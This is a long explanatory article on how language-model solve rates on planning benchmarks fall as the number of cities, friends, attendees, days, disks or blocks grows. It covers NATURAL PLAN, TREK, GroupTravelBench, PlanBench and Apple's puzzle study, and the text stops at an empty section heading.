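# How planning solve rates fall as problem size grows in language-model benchmarks

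## How benchmarks use cities, people and days to set difficulty

A planning benchmark for language models consists of a set of problems and a rule for judging the answers. Each problem, called an instance, requires the model to write a whole plan, such as an itinerary, a day of appointments or the moves of a puzzle. One instance might be a particular trip, with its cities, dates and flights. The solve rate is the share of instances for which the model's whole plan is correct. There is no partial credit, so an itinerary with nine cities in place and the tenth on the wrong day counts as a failure.

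Most of these benchmarks have a size setting, a number that designers vary to make instances harder. It may count cities on a trip, people to meet, days in a calendar or blocks in a stack. The solve rate often starts high and drops steeply as this number grows. Researchers disagree about what the drop means, and much of the disagreement is about how the benchmarks are built, including what gets bigger between a three-city trip and a ten-city one and which answers count as right.

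### How NATURAL PLAN makes its instances

Much of this debate draws on *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024), a test set from Google DeepMind. It uses everyday problems in plain English instead of the formal puzzles of older planning research. In each of its three tasks, the prompt includes the information a person would otherwise look up, such as flight connections, driving times or colleagues' calendars, so the model only has to plan.

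For trip planning, a program randomly picks 3 to 10 of the 48 most visited cities in Europe and gives each a stay of 2 to 7 days. It ties some cities to dates, for instance by having the traveller meet a friend in Paris from day 3 to day 5. It then lists which pairs of cities have direct flights, according to Google Flights, and the traveller may take only these flights. The model has to work out the order of the cities and the dates of each stay.

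In the meeting planning task, a visitor has one day in San Francisco to meet as many of 1 to 10 friends as possible. Each friend is in one part of the city for certain hours, the visitor wants a minimum time with each, and the driving times come from Google Maps. The best plan may not include everyone, as in a published example with three friends. John is on Nob Hill in the morning. The visitor wants at least 105 minutes with Joseph, who is available from 4:15 to 6:30 p.m., and at least 30 minutes with Andrew, who is in another district from 4:30 to 6:15 p.m. Meeting either Joseph or Andrew leaves too little time for the other, so the visitor can meet at most two friends.

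In calendar scheduling, the model must find a free half-hour or hour that suits everyone. The program fills each person's working hours with random half-hour meetings up to a preset total. Half the attendees get a busy calendar, with more than half their hours taken, and the other half get a light one. One group of instances fixes the day and varies the number of attendees from 2 to 7. Another keeps two attendees and varies the number of working days from 1 to 5.

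The whole set has 1,600 trips, 1,000 meeting problems and 1,000 calendar problems. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), which used the set to test a search method, reports 200 trips for each number of cities and 100 meeting problems for each number of friends.

### Adding constraints until one answer remains

A random trip with loose dates would usually have several good itineraries. Zheng and colleagues therefore add constraints until only one is left, so that they can mark a plan by comparing it with the single right answer. They do the same for calendars, either by asking for the earliest slot or by ruling out certain hours. In one example, Gerald and Melissa need to meet for half an hour on a Monday. They share five free slots that start on the hour or half-hour: 9:30, 11:00, 11:30, 4:00 and 4:30. Asking for the earliest makes 9:30 the only correct answer.

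In the benchmark's three-city example, a traveller has 14 days and wants to spend 7 in Reykjavik, 4 in London and 5 in Bucharest, meeting a friend in Bucharest between day 10 and day 14. Three cities can be visited in six orders, but the only direct flights are between Reykjavik and London and between London and Bucharest. London must therefore come second, which leaves two orders. Starting in Bucharest would put the traveller there on days 1 to 5, too early to meet the friend, so the only valid order is Reykjavik, London, Bucharest.

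The traveller stays in Reykjavik from day 1 to day 7 and flies to London on day 7. That day counts in both cities, so the four days in London are days 7 to 10. The flight to Bucharest is on day 10, and the stay there runs from day 10 to day 14. The stays add up to 7 + 4 + 5 = 16 days in a 14-day trip because days 7 and 10 are each counted twice. In general, a trip of T days through N cities has N − 1 flight days, so its stays must add up to T + N − 1 days.

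A flight day counts toward the stay in both cities. Anyone who assigns each day to only one city will have 16 days to fit into 14 and conclude that no plan exists. Zheng and colleagues never state this rule in the prompt, although the solved examples they place before each question follow it. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) rewrote the trip prompts to state every rule the scorer enforces, including this one.

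A larger instance follows the same arithmetic. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) reprints a six-city, 18-day trip from the benchmark. The stays add up to 23 days because each of the five travel days counts toward two cities. Dated events fix Tallinn on days 1–4, Bucharest on days 6–10 and Dublin on days 10–14. The gap between Tallinn and Bucharest fits exactly two two-day stays, on days 4–5 and 5–6, so Prague and Budapest go there and the five days in Split come last. Tallinn has a flight to Prague but none to Budapest, so Prague comes first. These few deductions rule out all but one of the 720 possible orders of the six cities.

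The puzzles in *ZebraLogic* (2025) also have a unique answer, but they are built from the opposite direction. They are logic grids, in which the solver uses a list of clues to match, for example, houses with owners, pets and drinks. The generating program starts with a finished grid, lists all the clues that hold in it, and then deletes clues one at a time for as long as only one grid fits, so that every remaining clue is needed. Zheng and colleagues do not claim that every constraint in their trips is needed, but many of the trips come close. Hou and Tang could often turn a trip with one valid itinerary into one with two to six by deleting a single sentence about an event. They also had to discard some trips that had more than one valid itinerary from the start, so Zheng and colleagues' procedure did not always produce a unique answer.

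### Comparing with a stored answer, or checking the rules

Zheng and colleagues score by exact match. Code extracts the day, origin and destination of every flight from the model's answer and compares them with the stored plan. The answer counts as correct only if every detail matches. The prompt includes five solved examples, partly so that models write in a format the code can read.

The main alternative is a plan checker, a program that ignores the stored answer and tests the plan against the rules, so any valid plan passes. Lee and colleagues wrote checkers for trips and for meetings. The meeting checker goes through the plan line by line, tracking the time and location. It adds the driving time for each journey and tests whether each friend is at the meeting place for long enough. The trip checker compares each stay with the requested length, each event with its dates and each move between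 cities with the list of flights. When Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, planned a five-city trip in a single attempt, it gave Madrid seven days instead of five and finished on day 19 of a 16-day trip. The checker can identify each of these errors. Lee and colleagues point out that checking a plan is often much easier than finding one, and a program that can check plans cannot necessarily produce them.

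If an instance has only one answer, exact match and a checker give the same result on any plan that the code can read. They can disagree when there are several answers. In the day with John, Joseph and Andrew, the stored plan has the visitor meet John and then Joseph. Meeting John and then Andrew also makes two meetings, but exact match would reject that plan. Trip and calendar tasks have the extra constraints to guard against this. Meeting planning has only the goal of meeting as many friends as possible, and different plans can reach the same total.

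Some researchers would drop all-or-nothing grading. Drchal (2026), in *Object Aligner*, calls exact match a brittle way to judge structured answers in general and offers a score that gives credit for the parts a model gets right. Solve rates give no partial credit, and nearly all the curves in this debate plot solve rates.

### What grows when the number grows

When the length of every stay is fixed, the order of the cities determines the rest of the itinerary, because the first stay begins on day 1 and each later one begins on the day the previous one ends. The search space, or set of candidate plans, therefore consists of every possible order of the cities. For N cities, that is N! orders (N × (N − 1) × … × 1), or 6 for three cities, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten.

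The length of a plan grows much more slowly than the number of possible city orders. In the format of the solved examples, a plan has one line for each stay and one for each flight, so N cities need 2N − 1 lines. Going from three cities to ten lengthens the plan from 5 lines to 19, not quite four times, while the number of possible orders grows about 600,000 times.

The number of possible meeting plans grows in a similar way, except that the visitor may also leave people out. If a candidate plan is any choice of friends in any order, one friend gives two candidates (meet or skip) and ten friends give about 9.9 million. Calendar scheduling has far fewer candidates. A working day from 9:00 to 17:00 has 16 half-hour slots, and a five-day week has 80. Adding attendees can only reduce the number of available slots. Lee and colleagues left calendar scheduling out of their experiments because checking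 the slots one by one solves it.

These counts are upper limits on how many orders a solver has to check. In the Reykjavik trip, the flights alone removed four of the six orders, and a methodical solver skips most of the 3.6 million orders of a ten-city trip. A conventional program could check even the full list quickly. None of this shows how well the raw count tracks difficulty for a language model.

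In logic grids, the number of possible fillings grows rapidly with puzzle size. A grid with N houses and M attributes has (N!)<sup>M</sup> of them, which is 4 for the smallest puzzles in *ZebraLogic* and about 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> for the largest, at six by six. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) uses a newer collection, ZebraExtreme, whose puzzles all belong to larger size classes than those in *ZebraLogic*.

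### When the plan itself gets longer

All the tasks so far are constraint satisfaction problems, in which the solver chooses values, such as dates and an order of cities, that must meet all the stated conditions at once. Sequential planning is different. *PLANET*, a survey of planning benchmarks (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), describes it in terms of states and actions. Each action changes the state, and the planner needs a series of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In Blocksworld, the classic example, the solver must rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time, using four actions (pick up, put down, stack, unstack). The solver may move only a block with nothing on top of it, so an early move can cover a block that must be moved later.

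Li and colleagues count both kinds as planning because they also treat the presence of constraints as a feature of planning. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* that the tasks in NATURAL PLAN are closer to constraint satisfaction, whereas PlanBench, a benchmark that includes Blocksworld, tests long sequences of actions. One of their results suggests that this distinction matters in practice. When they had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 translate problems into a formal language and passed them to a classical planner (a search program that finds plans without a language model), the model's solve rates rose sharply on PlanBench but stayed about the same on NATURAL PLAN.

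The Tower of Hanoi shows the contrast with trip planning most clearly. It has three pegs and n disks, stacked on one peg in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the n − 1 disks above it must move to the spare peg, and afterwards they must move onto it. The shortest solution for n disks therefore takes twice as many moves as the shortest for n − 1 disks, plus one. One disk takes one move, so two, three and four disks take 3, 7 and 15, and n disks take 2<sup>n</sup> − 1.

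| Size setting | Possible orders of the cities | Lines in the trip plan | Fewest moves in Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 9 | 31 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 15 | 255 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 19 | 1,023 |

A ten-city trip and a ten-disk tower are both size ten, but they make nearly opposite demands. Planning the trip requires a difficult choice and then 19 lines of text. The tower requires no searching if the solver knows the rule above, which *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) builds into a short program to generate solutions, but the solver must then write out more than a thousand moves without an error. Solve rates that fall as cities are added and solve rates that fall as disks are added could easily have different causes.

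The number of moves needed to solve a puzzle does not always grow exponentially with its size either. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple paper that relies on the Tower of Hanoi, also uses a puzzle in which n red and n blue checkers on a line must swap sides. This takes (n + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves, or 120 for ten checkers of each colour.

### Why designers like a number they can turn up

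Part of the appeal is that a program can generate new problems without end. Shojaee and colleagues turned to puzzles partly because, they say, the established mathematics benchmarks suffer from contamination, meaning that test questions have leaked into the text on which models train. In principle, a generator makes contamination easy to avoid, since there are more than 6.5 billion ways to pick ten cities out of 48, even before choosing dates. But this works only if someone keeps generating new problems. The official NATURAL PLAN release is a fixed file of 3,600 problems from 2024, so they may be in the training data of newer models.

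Automatic scoring is a second advantage, and it matters more as plans get longer, because a thousand Tower of Hanoi moves would be tedious to check by hand. Shojaee and colleagues use a simulator that tests each move and accepts any legal route to the goal, even if it is not the shortest. The simulator also finds the first illegal move, which comparing final answers cannot do.

Above all, setting difficulty by size lets a benchmark show how solve rates change as problems grow. The best of the five models that Zheng and colleagues tested solved 34.8% of the trips overall. A model that performed equally well at every size could have the same overall score, but every model they tested solved fewer than 5% of the ten-city trips. The precision of the solve rate at each size depends on the number of instances tested. With 200 trips per size, a true rate of 50% has a standard error of about 3.5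 percentage points. With the 25 samples per size that Shojaee and colleagues used, the standard error is 10 points, so a small difference between neighbouring sizes may be chance.

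## How solve rates fell as trips, meetings and schedules grew

Zheng and colleagues tested NATURAL PLAN on five models that were in use in the spring of 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google. None of them is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out its working before it answers, and none had tools for running programs or looking things up. Each prompt included five solved examples, but no model reached an exact match on half of the instances in any task.

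| Model | Trips (1,600 instances) | Meetings (1,000) | Calendars (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.3% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4 | 31.1% | 47.0% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.7% | 45.2% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25.6% | 23.9% | 34.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.8% | 39.1% | 48.9% |

### More cities, friends and attendees

These averages combine very different results for small and large instances. At ten cities, every model solved less than 5% of trips, which is fewer than 10 of the 200. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved about 557 trips in all, nearly all of them with three to nine cities, so it must have solved more than 39% of the trips in that range. By the same calculation, GPT-4 solved at least 34% of them.

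GPT-4o did far worse on trips than on the other two tasks. It solved 3.7% of the trips but 45.2% of the meeting problems, just behind GPT-4. A program that put the cities in a random order and then worked out the dates correctly would do almost as well on trips, averaging 2.7% over the eight sizes. It would solve one in six of the three-city trips, one in 24 of the four-city trips and almost none of the larger ones. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o struggled to understand and respect the flight connections and travel dates.

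Solve rates on meeting problems also dropped sharply as the number of friends grew. Every model scored below 10% on problems with more than eight friends. GPT-4, the best model on this task, solved 47.0% overall. Since it solved fewer than 20 of the 200 problems with nine or ten friends, it must have solved more than 56% of those with one to eight.

Solve rates in calendar scheduling fell with more attendees and more working days, but much less than in the other two tasks. The overall scores don't show this difference, because a steep curve that starts high can have the same average as a gentle one that starts lower. GPT-4 did better overall on meetings than on calendars, although its solve rate on meetings collapsed at the largest sizes. The calendar curves also cover a shorter range. No problem had more than seven attendees or five days, so these results don't show how ten attendees would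 have affected solve rates.

### Different examples and a second look

In one experiment with the trip prompts, Zheng and colleagues gave models five solved examples that all had either two cities fewer or two cities more than the trip to be planned. The easier examples, with fewer cities, generally worked better. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash were exceptions on trips with five to eight cities, where they had higher solve rates with the harder examples. Those sizes allow the cleanest comparison because they are the only ones for which the published set has trips both two cities smaller and two cities larger.

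In another experiment, the researchers asked each model to check its own plan and fix any mistakes. Solve rates dropped for every model, which means each one spoiled more correct plans than it repaired wrong ones. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost more than GPT-3.5. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the stronger models may be overconfident when they correct themselves. The difference is also partly due to GPT-3.5's low starting rate. It solved only 7.3% of the trips before checking, so it could not lose more than 7.3 points.

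The number of examples made a much larger difference. The researchers tested the models on a fifth of the instances and took the examples from the rest. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 2.7% of the trips with one example and 39.9% with 800. It solved 34.8% of the full set with only five examples, so most of the improvement probably came from the first few. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did best with 20 examples and got worse with more. These scores are averages over all trip sizes, so they show that the overall solve rate depends heavily on the prompt, but they don't show whether ten-city trips became any easier.

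### Longer trips

Other benchmarks make trips harder by adding days. TravelPlanner (Xie and colleagues, 2024) has 1,000 test requests for trips of three, five or seven days. The model searches six travel databases and plans the whole trip. A plan passes only if it meets every constraint, including the traveller's budget and common-sense rules. Scripts score the plans, but a language model first converts each plan into a fixed format, as Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TREK*, which introduces a newer travel benchmark. A conversion error could therefore make a good plan fail.

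In the first results, GPT-4 Turbo produced passing plans for 0.6% of the requests when it had to do its own searching. *TRIPSCORE* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models reached just 4.4% when they were given all the information and only had to plan. These scores are so close to zero that they hardly show differences between models, or between short and long trips. In 2025, however, Hao and colleagues reached 97% by combining a language model with a conventional planning algorithm.

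A decline in solve rates with problem size would be easier to see on TripScore, the benchmark that Qu and colleagues built from the data of the booking company Trip.com. Its test set has 1,219 requests, of which the researchers assembled 1,000 from popular destinations and trip lengths and real users wrote 219. Models get all the information in the prompt and use no tools. A plan must first pass format checks, which include a ban on invented hotels and attractions. It must then pass common-sense checks, such as whether it schedules visits during opening hours and lists activities in chronological order. On the assembled requests, 77.2% of GPT-4o's plans passed the first stage and 93.7% of those passed the second, so about 72% passed both. About 35% of the plans from Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, passed both.

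Both pass rates fell for every model without special training for the task as trips grew from one day to five. Qu and colleagues left out longer trips because they had too few of them. A later version of the paper, which adds newer models such as GPT-5.4, again reports a notable decline among models without that training.

Training made scores fall less as trips grew longer. The researchers first trained Qwen3-14B on example itineraries, which raised the share of plans that passed both stages from about 35% to 77%. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tried many plans and learned from scores based on the benchmark's own rules. This raised the share to about 80%, and the resulting model generally showed the smallest decline between one-day and five-day trips. Because it was trained on the same kind of request and the same rules used in the test, its steadier scores may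 not carry over to other planning tasks.

### Travel agents in 2026

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes single-traveller planning as close to saturation, which leaves little room to measure further progress, and tests planning for groups instead. Qi and colleagues keep the single request but ask for a plan that meets many requirements at once. A low score on either benchmark therefore doesn't show that models have failed to improve since 2024.

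In TREK, the model works as an agent, calling tools repeatedly to search an invented but consistent database of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 cities. It then submits a day-by-day plan. A program scores the plan against up to nine checks, and a single failure makes the whole plan count as wrong. The plan must include everything the traveller asked for, name only flights and places that exist in the database, stay within budget and respect opening hours. It must also leave enough time between stops, which for a journey by land is one minute per kilometre plus 15 minutes, with a minimum of 45 minutes. The bookings must suit the traveller, so someone who mentions a pet needs a hotel that caters for pets, even if they don't ask for one.

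TREK has 800 requests, of which 533 have a valid plan. The rest are impossible, and the agent should refuse them. In results from July 2026, the best of 15 agents, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6, produced a fully valid plan for 46.2% of the 533 (95% confidence interval 41.9% to 50.4%). The second-best, which used Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5, reached 17.1%, and the median was 6.6%. Qi and colleagues could not test Anthropic's Claude models, which were unavailable where they ran the experiments. They regard 46.2% as a lower bound on what the best models could do.

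When Qi and colleagues accepted 95% on each check instead of a perfect score, no agent had more than one additional plan pass, so the strict scoring does not seem to have rejected many nearly correct plans. Using more tokens (words or pieces of words) did not guarantee better plans. GPT-5.6 used about 46,000 tokens per request, while DeepSeek-V3.2 used about 270,000 and produced valid plans for only 4.9% of requests.

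One check tests whether the plan includes every city the traveller asked for. Every agent failed it more often on requests for several cities than on requests for one. GPT-5.6 failed on 0.4% of single-city requests and 9.6% of multi-city requests. Multi-city failure rates ranged from 6.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 47.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

The 9.6% is the failure rate on a single check, and it probably understates how often multi-city trips make the agent fail, because extra cities can cause other errors too. GPT-5.6's most common failure by far was overlooking needs that the traveller had implied but not stated, which happened on 53.7% of the requests with such needs. A plan has to meet these needs in every city where the traveller stays, so each added city is another chance to miss one.

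An agent may make at most 15 tool calls, however many cities are on the trip. By Qi and colleagues' method of counting, a round trip through three cities with a rental car in each takes at least 14 calls: four to find flights, three each for hotels, attractions and cars, and one to submit the plan, though an agent can use fewer by searching for several cities at once. One tool, which doesn't count toward the limit, calculates exactly the travel times that the scoring program requires. Qwen3-Next-80B used it on 95.6% of all requests but still failed the travel-time check on 93.8% of the requests to which the check applied.

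In GroupTravelBench, the agent plans a trip for two to six people in a group chat. A language model plays the travellers, each of whom has a hidden list of things they insist on, prefer, would rather avoid or refuse. Using ten travel tools, the agent has to discover these preferences by asking, settle any conflicts and produce one itinerary. Cheng and colleagues sorted 650 tasks into 200 easy, 250 medium and 200 hard ones by the number of people, days and cities taken together, then ran nine models three times on each task.

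The closest measure to a solve rate here is the share of itineraries that pass nine checks of whether the trip is physically possible. The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, reached 12%, and GPT-5.1 reached 1%. Cheng and colleagues report two other scores for easy, medium and hard tasks. The first averages this pass rate with three other measures: how many preferences the agent discovered, how evenly it satisfied the travellers, and how another language model rated the conversation. The second, group utility, adds points for each preference the trip satisfies, subtracts points for each one it violates, and averages the result over the travellers.

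| Model | Combined score (easy / medium / hard) | Group utility (easy / medium / hard) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.2 / 53.5 / 48.1 | 9.46 / 11.35 / 10.36 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.8 / 40.8 / 36.5 | 6.35 / 7.44 / 7.78 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 43.4 / 36.7 / 31.5 | 8.54 / 10.03 / 10.33 |

For all nine models, the combined score fell from easy to medium tasks and again from medium to hard, by 8 to 14 points in total. Yet group utility, measured on the same itineraries, was higher on hard tasks than on easy ones for all nine. A higher total doesn't necessarily mean a better plan, because longer trips to more cities probably offer more preferences to satisfy and so more points. The results also cannot separate the effect of a larger group from that of a longer trip, because group size and trip length vary together across the difficulty levels.

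### How the curves compare

In every comparison these studies make by size, pass rates were lower for problems with more cities, friends, attendees or days. This held when models had all the information in the prompt, and TREK's check for missing cities found a similar pattern for agents with tools. The size of the drop varied widely. In NATURAL PLAN, pass rates for trips and meetings fell almost to zero by ten cities or friends, while those for calendar scheduling declined gradually. In TREK, the best agent went from almost never leaving out a city to doing so on about one in ten multi-city requests.

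The scoring rule also affects the shape of the decline. Shim and Wei (2026), in *Constraint-aware path planning from natural language instructions using large language models*, gave GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B several kinds of routing problem and had them write out the routes without producing code. The simplest was the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. Ten cities allow 181,440 tours, all of them legal because the traveller can go directly between any two cities. Shim and Wei compare average tour length, so a slightly poor order makes the result only a little worse. In a ten-city trip from NATURAL PLAN, swapping two cities usually breaks a flight connection or a date, and the whole plan scores zero.

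The studies also cover different ranges of problem sizes, which makes the 2024 results hard to compare with those from 2026. The largest trips in GroupTravelBench have three cities, the same number as the smallest trips in NATURAL PLAN. GroupTravelBench's falling scores therefore cannot show whether the newer models still fail at ten cities.

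## The view that the drop shows a limit of reasoning

One reading of these curves is that language models have not really learned to plan. Someone who knows how to add numbers in columns can add ten-digit numbers as well as two-digit ones by repeating the same steps more times. By the same reasoning, a system that had learned a procedure for stacking blocks would keep applying it as the stacks grew. A model that solves small problems but fails on larger ones with the same rules must have solved the small ones some other way, probably by drawing on patterns from its training text.

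Puzzles suit this argument better than trip-planning or meeting-scheduling tasks because their rules fit in a paragraph and stay the same at every size, and some have a known procedure that a model could have learned. Most of the evidence for this view therefore comes from puzzles about stacking blocks, moving disks and crossing rivers.

### Planning or retrieval in PlanBench

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, point out that common-sense planning tasks make it hard to tell whether a model is planning or retrieving something from its vast knowledge. Their benchmark instead generates random problems in Blocksworld and in Logistics, a package-delivery domain. A classical planner solves each problem, and a plan checker tests the model's answer. One of the eight kinds of task directly tests whether the model can extract a general procedure from the specific plans it is shown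 and apply it to a new problem.

PlanBench also has disguised versions of its problems, which replace the usual words with misleading ones or random strings. The underlying problem is unchanged, so the disguise should make little difference to a system that works from the rules, but the language models of 2024 did far worse on the disguised versions. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested ten models without special reasoning training on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them in ordinary wording and at most 3.5% in disguise. Giving GPT-4 a translation back into ordinary words raised its solve rate on the disguised problems only to 10%.

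The same researchers then tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, within a week of its release in September 2024. They also added 110 larger problems.

| Blocksworld problems | Blocks | Steps in the shortest plan | o1-preview's solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | 3–5 | 2–16 | 97.8% |
| Misleading words | 3–5 | 2–16 | 52.8% |
| Random strings | 3–5 | 2–16 | 37.3% |
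| Ordinary wording, larger problems | 6–20 | 20–40 | 23.6% |

Moving one block takes two steps, one to lift it and one to set it down. The larger problems therefore need 10 to 20 block moves, compared with eight at most in the original set. The model solved 26 of the 110 larger problems, and most of those 26 had plans of fewer than 28 steps. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 of the smaller problems in every version, in about a quarter of a second each.

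Another test used 100 small problems that the researchers had made impossible by adding a contradictory goal. A systematic search would run out of options and report that no plan exists. The model identified 27% of the problems as impossible but wrote a full plan for 54%.

Valmeekam and colleagues still call o1 an approximate reasoner, whereas they call earlier models approximate retrievers. The random-string results support this distinction because o1 solved more than a third of those problems, which it is very unlikely to have seen in training. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), which adds Logistics problems, also credits o1 with abilities that earlier models lacked, but finds that these abilities were not robust. A separate study, *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (2024), found that o1-preview tracked the state of a problem less reliably as complexity increased.

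The figures for o1 are now out of date, and even at the time they may have understated the model's ability. Valmeekam and colleagues noticed that the number of reasoning tokens the preview version used levelled off on longer problems, as if it were capped, and warned that this could be lowering its scores.

### Apple's four puzzles

In 2025 Shojaee and colleagues ran the experiment that made this view widely known. They suspected that leaked questions were inflating models' mathematics scores, partly because of results on the AIME, an American competition for school students. People did better on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, but models did worse.

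They used four puzzles instead. Two were the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle described earlier, in which red and blue checkers swap sides. In the third, Blocks World, the blocks start in two stacks, and the solver must interleave them in one stack, using a third position as workspace. In the fourth, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river by boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat holds two people for puzzles with two or three pairs and three for larger ones.

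Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared reasoning models with closely related models that answer without long working: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. They also tested o3-mini at two settings and a smaller model trained on R1's output. They allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens and analysed 25 samples per model at each size, keeping only answers in the requested format. No model could use tools, a restriction they compare to an exam in which students must integrate by hand because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to test their understanding.

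On the smallest puzzles, non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, both kinds scored zero, even when the non-reasoning models were given more attempts to equalize computation.

The size at which solve rates collapsed varied greatly between puzzles. In River Crossing, they mostly collapsed at three pairs, which takes 11 crossings, and in the checkers puzzle at four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine disks. In Blocks World, it did not fail until 30 blocks.

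The models could produce a long plan in one puzzle and fail at a short one in another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. This fits the idea that the models relied on familiar patterns, but it is a guess, because the researchers could not inspect the training data. The explanation is also somewhat weakened by the fact that the best-known river-crossing puzzles, with three jealous husbands or three missionaries, are the same size as the one Claude failed.

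The reasoning models used more tokens as the puzzles got larger, until they neared the size at which their solve rates collapsed. They then began to use fewer, although they were mostly far below their token limits. The decline in token use was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues take it as a sign of a basic limit in how these models scale their reasoning. But token counts alone don't show why a model stops early. It may have no method to continue with, or its training may have discouraged very long answers.

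### Where the solutions went wrong

The researchers asked the models to write out a complete list of moves for each solution they considered, then ran their simulator on those lists as well as on the final answers. On easy puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and found the right one late. From eight disks upward, almost none of the solutions in its working were correct.

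With ten disks, Claude typically got through about 100 of the 1,023 moves before its first illegal one. With 12 disks, it sometimes failed before move 50. Shojaee and colleagues regard this as inconsistent with following an algorithm, and the structure of the puzzle strengthens their point. To move 12 disks to the third peg, the standard procedure first moves 11 to the second peg, which requires first moving ten to the third. The first 1,023 moves of the 12-disk solution are therefore identical to the whole ten-disk solution. A model following this procedure should be no more likely to make an error in the first 50 moves with 12 disks than with ten. With so few samples per size, some of the difference may be due to chance.

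A model normally picks each token partly at random, so a long answer gives it many chances to pick a bad one. When the researchers reran DeepSeek-R1 without this randomness, it failed at eight disks instead of nine on the Tower of Hanoi, and its solve rate on four-block problems fell from 44.1% to zero. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause of the drop, but not ordinary mistakes, which a model can make without any randomness.

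In one experiment, Shojaee and colleagues added pseudocode for a solution to the prompt, so that a model only had to carry out the steps. Following a method should take much less work than finding one, yet solve rates barely changed and collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. The researchers ran this test on the Tower of Hanoi and then on the checkers puzzle, where critics could not object that the models had already memorized the method.

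The two tests differ, however, in how much the pseudocode leaves the model to work out. The Tower of Hanoi pseudocode gives the exact sequence of moves. The checkers pseudocode is a procedure for trying every possible move from each position and backing up after a dead end, so a model that follows it still has to search and keep track of every position it abandons. Only the Tower of Hanoi result shows models failing at a task that requires no search.

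### Nine puzzles and a definition of collapse

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to newer models and more kinds of problem. They kept the Tower of Hanoi, the checkers puzzle and River Crossing, and added Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, water-jug problems, graph colouring, puzzles that substitute letters for digits, and Boolean satisfiability (choosing true or false for each variable so that a set of logical conditions holds). Each puzzle had five or six levels of difficulty. A program checked the answers of six reasoning models, all released in 2025.

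They also define collapse formally. If λ is the size of the problem and Acc(λ) the solve rate at that size, the collapse threshold is the λ at which |dAcc/dλ| is largest, which is where the solve rate changes fastest. Averaged over all models and puzzles, the steepest drop came between the third and fourth levels.

Almost any curve has a threshold under this definition, whether or not anything has collapsed. Solve rates of 100%, 85%, 65%, 50% and 35% over five levels fall fairly steadily, but the threshold would be between the second and third levels because the drop there is slightly larger than the others. The threshold's position also depends on how the designers spaced the levels. If they skip many sizes between the third and fourth levels, the drop there will look sudden. The stronger evidence for collapse is that many models went from solving a puzzle to failing it completely within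 a level or two.

On the Tower of Hanoi, all six models solved the first two levels, and only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got past the third. All six solved the first three levels of the water-jug problems, only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth, and none solved the fifth. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 solved even the easiest level of Sudoku.

The models also differed greatly. GPT-5 Pro answered about 80% of its tests correctly and solved satisfiability problems up to the sixth level, while most of the others began to fail at the third. Kimi K2 gave no complete, readable answer in nearly half of its tests. DeepSeek V3.2 failed early on several puzzles but was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube.

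Utsho and colleagues treat this unevenness as part of the evidence for a limit of reasoning. They argue that a general ability to reason should carry over from one puzzle to the next, whereas a collection of learned tricks would work on some puzzles and not on others. GPT-5 Pro, the best model, fits the description of learned tricks less well than the rest because it was strong on nearly every puzzle. Their explanation of which puzzles are hard is also shaky. They list Rubik's Cube among the puzzles on which models collapse earliest, but all six models solved its first three levels.

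### The argument step by step

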